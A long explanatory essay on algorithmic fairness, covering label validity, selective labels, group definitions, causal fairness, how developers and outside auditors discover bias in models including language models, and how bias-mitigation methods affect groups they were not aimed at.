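*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats cases like this as failures of measurement. Developers infer "need" or "risk" from something they can record, and the inference rests on assumptions. Social scientists test such assumptions by asking whether a measurement is reliable (it gives similar results when nothing has changed) and valid (it captures what it is supposed to capture). For example, one unreliable method of scoring teachers by their students' test results gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

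The cost label had a validity problem because it left out untreated illness. Comparing a measure with other measures of the same thing can expose such a problem, but only if the others don't share it. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that treats arrests as crimes. Collecting more data doesn't correct errors that differ by group. On dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by a larger amount, so averaging thousands of profiles would still exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

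Labels can also be someone's judgment, as some were in Amsterdam's welfare model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

When arrests are used as labels, researchers can work out how much an error in them would matter. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked what would happen to the COMPAS results if white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but escaped arrest more often. Equal base rates can remove the conflict between fairness measures, so one might expect the gaps to shrink.

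Out of every 100 white defendants, about 39 were recorded as reoffending and 61 were not. COMPAS labeled 14 of the 61 high-risk, a false positive rate of 23%. Suppose 12 of the 61 had committed new crimes without being caught, which would raise the white reoffending rate to the 51% recorded for Black defendants. If COMPAS had labeled all 12 low-risk, the true false positive rate would be 14 out of 49, or 29%. If it had labeled all 12 high-risk, the rate would be 2 out of 49, or 4%. The recorded false positive rate for Black defendants was almost twice 23%, so a large gap remains in both cases. Fogliato and colleagues found that most ways of dividing the 12 between the two labels would make the gaps larger than the recorded ones.

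This calculation assumes that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were accurate. The researchers call these assumptions implausible but say they don't change the results qualitatively. They also say that the evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for drug crimes, while the limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal enforcement has little effect on those arrests. Arrest is therefore probably a better label for a tool that predicts violence than for one that predicts any new offense.

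### Outcomes that nobody observed

Even accurate labels may be available for only some people. Lenders face the same selective labels problem as employers, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The missing labels can make unequal error rates look equal.

Suppose a bank tests a new lending tool on its old loans. In each of two groups, A and B, 100 applicants would have repaid, but the bank's loan officers were stricter with group B.

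| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Received a loan in the past | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, the new tool approves | 72 | 36 |
| Did not receive a loan | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, the new tool approves | 10 | 30 |

The bank can see only the first two rows, where the tool approves 90% of good payers in both groups. Across all good payers, it approves 82% in group A and 66% in group B. The tool treats the two groups alike within each category. The gap arises because loan officers turned away a larger share of the good payers in group B, and these people tend to have weaker applications on paper.

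If past decision-makers gave one group more benefit of the doubt, a tool that equalizes error rates in their records can still disadvantage the other group when used on everyone. Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that this happens under fairly general conditions.

New York's stop-and-frisk records, for example, include only people whom the police stopped. Researchers used these records to train a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, and set a separate cutoff for each racial group so that the model targeted 11% of the innocent people in each. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by precinct and race, and estimated that the model would target 11% of innocent white New Yorkers, 14% of Black, 15% of Black Hispanic and 20% of white Hispanic New Yorkers. The estimate assumes that, within each precinct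 and racial group, the people whom the police stopped resemble those they didn't. This is doubtful, since officers choose people who look suspicious to them.

A bank that tests its *current* rule on its own borrowers learns even less. The rule accepted all of them, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group. The measured gap between groups is therefore always zero, whatever the true gap is, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*.

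The bank could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in those predictions also distort the gap. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the size of the distortion. For the share of each group able to repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the bank rejects and ε is the average amount by which it overestimates repayment among the people it rejects. Suppose it rejects 60% of group B and 20% of group A, and overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points in both. This adds 6 points to B's estimated share and 2 points to A's. If B's true share is 4 points lower than A's, the bank will report no gap at all.

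*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that, in general, nobody can determine outcome-based fairness measures from such data without further assumptions. Statistical parity is an exception because it depends only on decisions. A bank can also collect the missing outcomes by lending to some people it would normally reject, at the risk of losing money. Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm that encourages this exploration, and in partly simulated settings it did about as well as one that had access to every true outcome.

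An auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion without collecting the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm efficient, meaning that no alternative could be fairer without being less accurate. If none would, the algorithm could be improved whatever the missing outcomes are.

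### Wrong labels and missing people need different corrections

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) compare two ways in which data can misrepresent a fair world. Label bias means that everyone is in the data but some people have the wrong label, while selection bias means that the labels are right but some people are missing. They prove that when both groups truly have the same base rate, equalizing their selection rates is a suitable target under label bias but can overshoot under selection bias.

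Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. In each group, 40 of the 50 people with a degree are qualified, as are 10 of the 50 without one. If half of the qualified people in group B are missing from the records, 30 people with a degree and 45 without remain. A model with the correct probabilities would still give everyone with a degree an 80% chance of being qualified and everyone else a 20% chance. Its average prediction would be 50% for group A but 44% for the people from group B who remain in the data. To make those averages equal, a developer would have to raise group B's scores above their true values or lower group A's below theirs.

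In experiments on artificial data, a method that reduces the gap during training performed best of those tested when the labels were wrong, but it disadvantaged one of the groups when people were missing from the data. Reweighting also performed poorly when people were missing, although it should suit that problem because it gives more influence to underrepresented combinations of group and outcome. Favier and colleagues can't fully explain why.

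The theorems assume that errors and omissions depend only on a person's group and true outcome, and real data can easily contain both at once. A developer can sometimes use the data to rule out one kind of bias, but not to measure how strong the remaining kind is. That requires outside knowledge of how the records came about.

### Who decides which group a person belongs to?

Race and gender categories also involve assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the meanings of these categories vary between cultures and over time. They recommend letting people report their own race and gender, which reduces harmful errors, but someone still has to decide which categories to offer and how to combine the answers.

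Obermeyer and colleagues took patients' self-reported race from hospital records and counted everyone who identified as Black as Black, even if they also identified as Hispanic or as another race. In the stop-and-frisk study, Black Hispanic people had their own category. Kallus and Zhou merged Asian and Native American people into "Other" because there were relatively few of them.

These choices can change the result. Suppose an auditor of the stop-and-frisk model had merged white and white Hispanic New Yorkers into one white group. If the two groups contained the same number of innocent people, the merged group's rate of wrongful targeting would be 15.5%. The auditor would then report that the model wrongly targeted Black people (14%) *less* often than white people.

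Many organizations don't record race at all, so auditors may try to infer it from names or addresses. Jacobs and Wallach consider this likely to cause harm even when people do it carefully. Inferring race can also make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. For example, if a firm selects 50% of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 30% of the 1,000 in group B, and the auditor assigns a random fifth of each group to the other group, the selection rates appear to be 46% and 34%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

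The errors may not be random, however. Suppose the auditor uses addresses and correctly identifies 600 members of group B who live in segregated neighborhoods, where the firm selects 20%. The auditor wrongly places the other 400, of whom the firm selects 45%, in group A. The inferred rates are about 49% for group A and 20% for group B, and the gap *grows* to 29 points. The auditor can't tell which kind of error has occurred without knowing some people's true group membership.

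### Counterfactual fairness depends on a causal diagram

Some researchers would replace comparisons between groups with a requirement called counterfactual fairness, under which the prediction for each person must be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to a different group. To apply it, a developer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, works out which of the person's features would have been different, and removes those features' influence on the prediction.

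Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of work visas. An applicant's country of origin may influence both their religion and their chance of getting a visa, and religion may also affect the decision directly. But data from such a system could look identical to data from one in which religion has no direct effect. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a causal model with unobserved variables generally can't be tested for correctness without other untestable assumptions.

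A correction can create unfairness if its causal model leaves out a cause. Suppose applicants of one religion score 10 points lower on average on a language test, only because many come from a country whose schools seldom teach the language. A developer who has no data on country might treat religion as the cause and add 10 points to the score of every applicant of that religion. An applicant of that religion who grew up speaking the language gets the 10 points, while an applicant of another religion who went to school in that country gets none. The original scores were counterfactually fair with respect to religion, but the corrected scores are not, because changing an applicant's religion would now change their score.

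Kusner and Loftus warn that bad causal models can make discrimination worse, citing work by Kilbertus and co-authors on unmeasured causes. They recommend stating any assumptions about these causes and checking how much the conclusion changes if their effects are stronger or weaker than assumed. Experiments can test some of the assumed causal links, for example by sending doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. But a name is only a small part of ethnicity, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination.

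### Analysis choices that look neutral

After settling the labels and groups, an analyst still has to choose how to express the gap between groups. If a firm advances 98% of one group and 95% of another, the second group's selection rate is 97% of the first's. This satisfies the US guideline that each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest. But the firm rejects 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, so people in the second are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

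Ferrara argues that a fixed limit on the size of a gap between groups flags noise in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. With selection rates near 50%, a 5-point limit would flag a 10-point gap between two groups of 20 people, although chance could easily produce a gap that size, since the standard error is about 16 points. The same limit would miss a 2-point gap between two groups of 50,000, which is more than six standard errors. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify groups too small to support a conclusion.

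The measured gap between groups can also depend on the cutoff a model uses to declare a match. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tested a face-recognition model on photographs grouped by the first letter of each person's name. As the cutoff rose, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups fell from about 17 points to 7. These groups have no demographic meaning, so the result doesn't measure racial or gender bias.

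Alsayed also concludes that fairness measures contradict one another, because the face-recognition model scored between 1.10 and 1.14 on a new index where 0 means perfect agreement. The evidence is weak. In the study's example results, accuracy falls steadily from the first group to the fourth while both error rates rise, so all three measures agree about which groups fare worse. But the index compares accuracy (where higher is better) directly with error rates (where lower is better). Converting accuracy into an error rate first lowers the index for the example results from about 0.9 to about 0.02.

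An analyst can guard against such accidents by running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting the full range of results. Three possible labels, three cutoffs, two ways of drawing the groups and two ways of expressing the gap give 36 results, and the choice of whether to pool different jobs doubles that to 72. An analyst who publishes only one of these results may have picked the most convenient one.

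## How do developers learn which biases to look for?

An analyst who runs every combination of labels, cutoffs and groups still tests only the ones they thought to include. If nobody suspects that a hiring tool treats older women differently, none of the 72 results will be about them. So it matters how developers come to suspect a bias.

### What developers say about their own work

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 industry practitioners. Interviewees often said they learned of serious problems from customer complaints or, worse, the press. One engineer working on image classification saw no alternative to releasing the model and finding out whether "someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that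 their team often discovered serious issues only after release, despite testing with users.

Those user tests are often small. A chatbot researcher described recruiting 8 or 10 participants at a time. If a test has ten participants drawn at random, a group that makes up 5% of users will be missing from it about 60% of the time. Of the survey respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected they might have missed some.

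Developers may not know which groups to compare either. A technical director told the researchers that people usually start with attributes like ethnicity and gender, but for software that grades essays, the important distinction may be whether the writer is a native speaker. Sometimes a team can't fix a bias even after customers point it out. One image-captioning system recognized celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. A developer on the team explained that it was hard to add more photographs of Taiwanese celebrities, for example, because nobody on the team knew what they looked like.

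Holstein and colleagues recruited some of their interviewees from teams whose products had already received bad press, so the interviews may exaggerate how often teams learn of bias from the press. But the interviewees may also have cared about fairness more than most developers, in which case typical teams probably look less hard for bias. Some teams did find problems themselves. One credited a carefully designed test set with revealing that its image captioner often labeled female doctors as nurses.

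*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries, describes similar habits. When asked for an example of a fairness concern, half described a problem with the balance or coverage of their data. An engineer in Ecuador, for instance, had found that a model trained on US data recognized Black Ecuadorians poorly. Several used ordinary accuracy measures to check fairness, and one said that a model for a Covid-19 dataset is fair if its accuracy exceeds 80%. Such a check can't reveal a gap between groups, as the hiring tool with a 5% overall error rate showed. Ten practitioners reported that their organizations kept no official record of fairness requirements, so a team may have to rediscover what earlier teams learned.

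For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a South American software company and found that they mostly improvised their fairness tests. Several blamed deadlines, a complaint that also came up in Malone-Gawu's interviews with nine practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025). One interviewee at the software company said the team's lack of diversity had made some types of bias harder to identify.

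Interviews can't test this common view. People can describe the biases they found late, but they can't describe the ones they never found or know what a different team would have noticed.

### Would different programmers build fairer models?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran an experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were from a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's math scores from the kind of biographical facts found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people whose true scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions in total.

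The researchers assigned the engineers at random to one of four conditions:

- training data with realistic sample selection problems, meaning that the people in the data did not properly represent the population;
- training data without those problems;
- the flawed data, plus a short reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the flawed data, the reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting for sample selection.

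Within each condition, they also varied how strongly they rewarded good performance. They tested for gender bias directly by giving the finished algorithms pairs of profiles that differed only in gender.

The flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came, unexpectedly, from engineers who had that data working harder and responding more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, such as misses of ten points in random directions. It did little to correct bias, which is a consistent error such as scoring women five points too low on average. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

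Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that algorithms were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. The study is more informative about gender than about race, because 29% of the engineers were women but only about 5% were Black or Latino.

Diversity helped in another way. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated with each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's removed more error than averaging two men's. If two sets of predictions have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

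σ² × (1 + ρ)/2.

Suppose the correlation ρ between two people's errors is 0.6 for two men and 0.2 for a man and a woman. Averaging their algorithms' predictions then lowers the error variance to 80% of its original level for the two men and to 60% for the mixed pair. Averaging does not remove errors that both algorithms share, so if both score women five points too low, their average does too.

The experiment therefore supports building teams whose members make different mistakes. It doesn't support the idea that hiring a woman or a minority engineer will by itself make the code less biased. But every engineer received the same task and the same target to predict, so the experiment didn't test whether a more varied team would have questioned the target or thought of a group that others overlooked. The team that couldn't recognize foreign celebrities lacked knowledge that other people have.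 Holstein and colleagues think more diverse recruitment may help in such cases, but they doubt that any single team would know enough about every culture where a global product is used.

Asking developers to examine themselves for prejudice is also unlikely to be enough. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues described a "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think they are less prone to common biases than others are. Pronin argues that people judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which seldom reveals a bias because biases mostly operate outside awareness. This suggests that a developer who sincerely finds no prejudice in their own thinking has learned little about whether their model is biased. It may also be why Cowgill and colleagues' reminder had so little effect on bias, though they didn't test this.

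### What happens when outsiders find the bias

The best-known example of outsiders discovering a bias is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru found this by building a new test set from photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin type. Darker-skinned people made up only about 5% of the faces in some datasets of the time. If darker-skinned women are 2% of a test set, an error rate of 34.7% among them adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate, which a developer could easily overlook.

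The two researchers sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii before naming them in public. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up published in 2019, reports an August 2018 retest of the three companies' systems. All three had released new versions within seven months. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The error rate for lighter-skinned men hadn't risen at any of the three.

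The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, well above the rates of the companies that Gender Shades had named. This gap doesn't prove that public naming made the difference, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Kairos had also discussed the first audit publicly, so ignorance of the problem can't explain its results.

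Later evidence makes it more plausible that naming companies had an effect. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several companies' systems on a different set of photographs, after Amazon had also faced a public audit and updated its system. In gender classification, the gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was now 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, compared with 19.1 for another company, Clarifai. But companies with small gaps on this task still had large ones on others. *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that the auditors tested. If so, developers learn about one bias from an outside audit but don't change how they look for others.

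### Searching automatically for unexpected biases

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tried to find biases in language models without listing them in advance. Their automated four-step method looks for traits that change a model's decision but that the model doesn't cite as a reason.

1. **Propose traits.** Software sorts the inputs, such as CVs, into ten clusters of similar ones. A language model reads three from each cluster and proposes traits that might influence a decision. It receives only the inputs, not the tested model's answers.
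2. **Vary the inputs.** For each trait, a language model writes two versions of an input, one with the trait and one without it or with its opposite. Another model discards traits whose two versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
3. **Test the effect.** The tested model makes a decision on each version, and software counts how often the decision changes.
4. **Check the stated reasoning.** The tested model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The method drops a trait if the reasoning cites it as a justification in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

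The third step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both versions get the same decision. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the candidate speaks Spanish. It accepts only the Spanish speaker in 95 pairs and only the other candidate in 55, so the acceptance rate is 4 percentage points higher for Spanish speakers. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 900 times.

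The method tests between 30 and 190 traits per model, so some unlikely splits will appear by luck. It therefore divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of traits. With 100 traits, it accepts only results that chance would produce less than once in 2,000 times. The Spanish result would fail this test, so the software would draw more CVs. If the same proportions held for 2,000 pairs (190 against 110), chance would produce the split less than once in 200,000 times. To save computation, the method stops testing traits early if they look unlikely to pass.

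Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found 52 biases of this kind, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Most concerned gender, race or ethnicity, and all the gender effects favored women. Other researchers had already chosen to test for gender and race effects in the same hiring data, and had found both.

The method also found effects that a standard audit by race and sex would have missed. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates 4 percentage points more often when their CVs mentioned Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Two versions of Google's Gemma approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the application used formal language. In one pair of applications, an applicant with a good credit score wanted a loan for a vacation. The model approved the formal version because the applicant's finances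 were strong, but rejected the casual version because it treated the vacation as a warning sign.

These are biases in the statistical sense, and Arcuschin and colleagues let the user decide which are wrong. A lender might argue that careful writing indicates a careful borrower. But writing style could be a proxy for education or class, and the applicant's finances were the same in both versions.

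To check the method, the researchers gave a model hidden instructions to favor or penalize certain traits, and the method found the bias in 34 of 40 cases. A single run on an ordinary model can miss some biases. In five runs on the same model, the method found a gender effect every time but an effect of English proficiency only four times. About a third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, but these intervals generally overstate the uncertainty because they treat the two versions of each input as unrelated samples, whereas the test pairs them.

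Developers who want to know about every bias should also look at the traits that the fourth step removes. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often mentions applicants' demographics, so the method dropped ten traits that it had flagged in other models. The method flagged no biases for Grok in university admissions, but Arcuschin and colleagues say that the underlying biases still exist.

The method's greatest limitation is that it can test only the traits that a language model proposes in the first step. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding ideas from human experts. The proposing model learned from much the same kinds of text as the models being tested, so they may well have the same gaps. The 85% success rate with planted biases doesn't settle how serious this problem is, because someone had to think of those biases to plant them.

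A longer list has the same weakness. *Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh et al., 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to search 150,000 photo captions for possible biases. After cleaning, the list covered 31 categories and 9,594 subgroups, compared with 11 categories in BBQ, a widely used test. But one example asks about the weather in a caption about a woman with an umbrella, which has little to do with unfair treatment. And a trait that photo captions rarely mention, such as a criminal record, is unlikely to make the list however many captions the model searches.

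### Protecting groups that nobody has named

Some training methods are meant to protect groups that no one has named in advance. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a very large collection. The collection might contain every group defined by up to three yes-or-no features. With 50 features, that is more than 150,000 groups.

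An algorithm searches this collection for a group whose scores are wrong, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more large errors. In the earlier example, all the women had a score of 0.5, although 80% of the younger half reoffended and only 20% of the older half did. The algorithm would raise the younger women's scores to 0.8 and lower the older women's to 0.2. This also makes the predictions more accurate, reducing the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. Because every correction reduces the error, the process eventually stops.

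*Multiaccuracy* (2018) tests a weaker version, which requires only that errors within each group average about zero. One experiment imitates the conditions of Gender Shades. In other case studies, the method improved accuracy for sizeable subgroups even though it used few examples to look for errors.

Multicalibration still depends on groups that a computer can identify from the available data. If the records contain neither age nor anything correlated with it, no combination of features will pick out older women. A group must also be large enough for the algorithm to distinguish a real error from noise. The method also takes the labels as given, so a health algorithm whose cost predictions were calibrated for every group would still have underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

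In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a model to do well for the worst-off group without knowing who belonged to it. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which can be low even when the model works badly for a small group. The problem can get worse over time, because badly served users stop using the product and later versions have even less data about them.

Hashimoto and colleagues' method concentrates on the examples with the largest errors. It ignores every example whose error is below a threshold and weights the others by how far their errors exceed it. With a threshold of 1, examples with errors of 1, 2 and 5 get weights of 0, 1 and 4. This can protect a group that nobody has identified, because the average error of any group that makes up at least a tenth of users can't be higher than the average for the worst-served tenth. Reducing the largest errors therefore lowers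 the highest average error that any such group could have. Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete system and found that it increased satisfaction among minority users.

The developer has to choose the smallest group size the method will protect, and smaller groups have no guarantee of protection. The method also assumes that a large error means the model is serving someone badly. If the label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as a large error, and training will give that record extra weight. The method doesn't identify the group it has helped, so the developer doesn't learn what the bias was.

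### Asking the public to look

Companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws in their software, and a few have tried the same with bias. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding biases in the algorithm that cropped photos in its users' feeds. Users had complained that it favored white faces over Black ones, and the company had already compared its results by race and gender, but contestants thought of other comparisons. The winner generated variations of faces and showed that the algorithm favored people who looked younger and slimmer and had lighter skin. Another entrant found that it favored Latin script over Arabic script in images that contained text.

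Users can also audit a system without a contest. *WeAudit* (2025) describes tools for users who audit generative AI and for the developers who work with them. Holstein and colleagues found that development teams struggled to tell whether a complaint was a one-off or part of a pattern. Of the survey respondents asked about a tool for finding more instances of a reported problem, 62% said it would be very or extremely useful.

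Bounties and user audits rely on people who choose to report problems. Suppose a product fails 1,000 people in each of two groups. If 2% of those people in the first group complain and 0.2% in the second, the developer receives 20 complaints from one group and 2 from the other, and may conclude that the second group has hardly any problems. People who don't speak the company's language, or who gave up on the product long ago, are especially easy to miss.

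People also have to be able to notice the bias. Anyone can spot a badly cropped photograph, but a rejected job applicant can't know what the model would have decided if the CV had mentioned Spanish. The patients whom the cost-predicting health algorithm passed over couldn't have known that equally sick patients were getting extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues needed access to hospital records to discover the disparity.

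## What happens to groups the correction did not consider?

Once developers have found a bias, they choose a method to reduce it and check whether the gap between the groups has narrowed. Because they check only the groups they had in mind, they can't tell whether the correction has made things worse for anyone else. They also can't tell from the size of the gap whether it narrowed mainly because the better-off group now does worse.

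### How often corrections work on their own terms

Mitigation methods often fail to narrow even the gap they target. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks. Each task paired a public dataset with one protected attribute, such as the COMPAS records with race. They trained seven models for each task, ran every combination 50 times and compared the results with uncorrected models. On average across four measures, the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases.

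| Gap between groups | Cases in which it shrank significantly |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | 59% |
| True positive rate | 52% |
| Average of the gaps in true and false positive rates | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 24% |

The other 54% includes cases with no clear change, so it doesn't measure how often the method did harm. But in 25% of individual runs, the method made both fairness and predictive performance worse. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases.

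Some of these failures come from the conflict between fairness measures. One method, reject option classification, changes borderline decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group. When the researchers tuned it to equalize selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the selection-rate gap in only 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates in 22.6%.

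A developer can also narrow a gap by making the model perform worse. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with a baseline that replaces a random share of the model's decisions with the most common outcome in the data. When that share reaches 100%, everyone gets the same decision, so selection rates are equal but the model is useless. In 77% of runs, more than for any other method, reweighting either improved both fairness and performance or offered a better trade-off between them than the baseline did. It made both worse in 12% of runs. No method was best in every comparison, and the one that ranked first most often did so in 30% of them.

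These are results on benchmarks, because companies rarely release the data and code behind systems that make sensitive decisions.

### When correcting for sex widens the gap by race

Those tests, led by Zhenpeng Chen, considered one protected attribute at a time. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) used five datasets with two protected attributes each, usually sex and race. They applied 11 correction methods to one attribute and measured fairness on the other. The methods reduced fairness on the other attribute in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and the worst method did so in 88.3%.

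The 57.5% is less alarming than it looks because it includes any fall in the average of 20 runs, however small. A correction with no real effect on the other attribute would still seem to harm it about half the time. The share of scenarios with a statistically significant and "large" fall in fairness is a better guide, and it averaged 29.1%. "Large" means roughly that a randomly picked corrected run was more biased than a randomly picked uncorrected one at least 71% of the time, so a small but very consistent change can qualify.

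Three of the methods, including reject option classification and Fair-SMOTE, caused a large fall in more than 60% of scenarios, while five others, including reweighting, did so in fewer than 5%. Fair-SMOTE adds artificial records to balance the training data, but balancing the data by sex can leave it more unbalanced by race.

With reject option classification, the harm arises because some groups have more applicants near the cutoff than others. Suppose a hiring tool favors men over women and white applicants over non-white ones. White men tend to score well above the cutoff and non-white women well below it. Non-white men and white women each have one advantage and one disadvantage, so more of them are borderline. In the invented figures below, each group has 100 applicants, and the developer corrects for sex by rejecting 20 borderline men and advancing 20 borderline women.

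| | Advanced before | Advanced after |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60 | 55 |
| Non-white men | 40 | 25 |
| White women | 40 | 55 |
| Non-white women | 20 | 25 |

Before the correction, the tool advanced 50% of men and 30% of women. It now advances 40% of each, so a test by sex shows no gap. But 15 of the 20 men it newly rejects are non-white, and 15 of the 20 women it newly advances are white. As a result, the share of white applicants it advances has risen from 50% to 55%, while the share of non-white applicants has fallen from 30% to 25%, widening the gap by race from 20 points to 30.

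The result would be different if sex and race were correlated. Suppose that 160 of the 200 men are white and 160 of the 200 women are non-white, and that each of the four groups starts with the same selection rate as before. The tool then advances 56% of men and 24% of women, and also 56% of white applicants and 24% of non-white applicants. To equalize the sexes, the developer has to reject 32 men and advance 32 women. If 20 of those men are white and 20 of those women are non-white, the racial gap shrinks from 32 points to 24. If all the men were white and all the women non-white, correcting for sex would also correct for race.

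Chen and colleagues found some support for this in their data. The more positively the two attributes were correlated, the less often correcting for one reduced fairness on the other (a rank correlation of −0.64 across ten tasks). But the attributes were almost uncorrelated in every dataset (−0.07 to 0.10). Two medical datasets had nearly identical correlations, yet the methods reduced fairness on the other attribute in about 69% of scenarios in one and 50% in the other. Correlation can therefore explain only part of the side effect.

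Later work suggests that developers can largely avoid increasing bias on attributes they aren't correcting for. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods and found that five changed bias on the uncorrected attribute by less than 5% on average. Newer methods don't always avoid the problem. Fair-SMOTE, from 2021, and FairGenerate, a similar method from 2025, both roughly doubled that bias on two of three measures. Both create artificial records, which can change how every feature in the data relates to the outcome.

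Two of the five safer methods are versions of the researchers' own method, which changes only the protected attribute. In the earlier example of past employees, 50 of 100 people in group A had good reviews, as did 20 of 100 in group B. The simpler version would pick 23 of the well-reviewed people in A at random and record them as members of B. In the training data, 27 of 77 people in A and 43 of 123 in B would then have good reviews, or 35% in each group. Everyone's review, sex and work history stay the same, so the relabeling has little effect on other comparisons.

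An average change near zero can hide harm, because increases in bias in some scenarios cancel decreases in others. FairMask, one of the five, changed bias on the other attribute by at most 3.5% on average in this comparison. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, it reduced fairness on the other attribute in half the scenarios, with a large effect in 18%. A developer who chooses one of these methods still has to check how it affects the other attribute in their own data.

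### Fair to women and to Black people, but not to Black women

Checking each attribute separately can also miss bias against people with a particular combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population divided equally by sex and race, and a tool that gives a positive decision only to Black men and white women. The tool selects half of each sex and half of each racial group, so separate tests by sex and race would both show perfect statistical parity, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

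They call this "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not anyone intends it. They found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common corrections, including reweighting, often satisfied a fairness measure for each attribute while substantially violating it for combinations of attributes.

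The obvious response is to correct for both attributes together. Correcting for one and then the other is unreliable because the second set of weights or adjustments can undo the first. When Chen and colleagues applied the methods to both attributes at once, reweighting narrowed the largest gap between any two of the four subgroups in 90% of scenarios. The best method narrowed it in 98%, and reject option classification in only 7%.

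Including the second attribute reduced accuracy only slightly more, with the average loss rising from 2.1% to 2.4%. The loss in F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. The F1 loss matters when positive cases are rare, because a model can then miss most of them and still be accurate overall.

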